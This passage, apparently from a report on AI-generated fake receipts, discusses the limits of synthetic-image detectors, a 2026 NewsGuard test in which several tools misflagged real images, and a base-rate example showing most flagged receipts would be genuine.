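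The alternative is software that looks for traces of generation in the image itself. Zhu and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks for such detectors: TextFake, for text-heavy images, and SafeIMG, for images in high-risk situations. They point out that recognising an image as synthetic doesn't show that it serves a harmful purpose, so these detectors have the same basic limit as provenance marks.

Detection tools also raise false alarms. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five of them in 2026. IDMO's *Audit*, a summary of the results, reports that three frequently mistook real images for fakes. The head of ZeroGPT, which makes one of the tools, told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can cause this error. Both are common when employees upload photographs of receipts.

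Even a detector with a fairly low error rate would lead to many wrong accusations. Suppose one receipt in 100 is fake, and a detector catches every fake but also flags 5 per cent of genuine receipts. Only about one in six flagged receipts would then be fake. Instead of relying on the image, an employer can check the claim against company card payments, which exposes an invented purchase whether the forger used an image model, a template or ordinary editing software.
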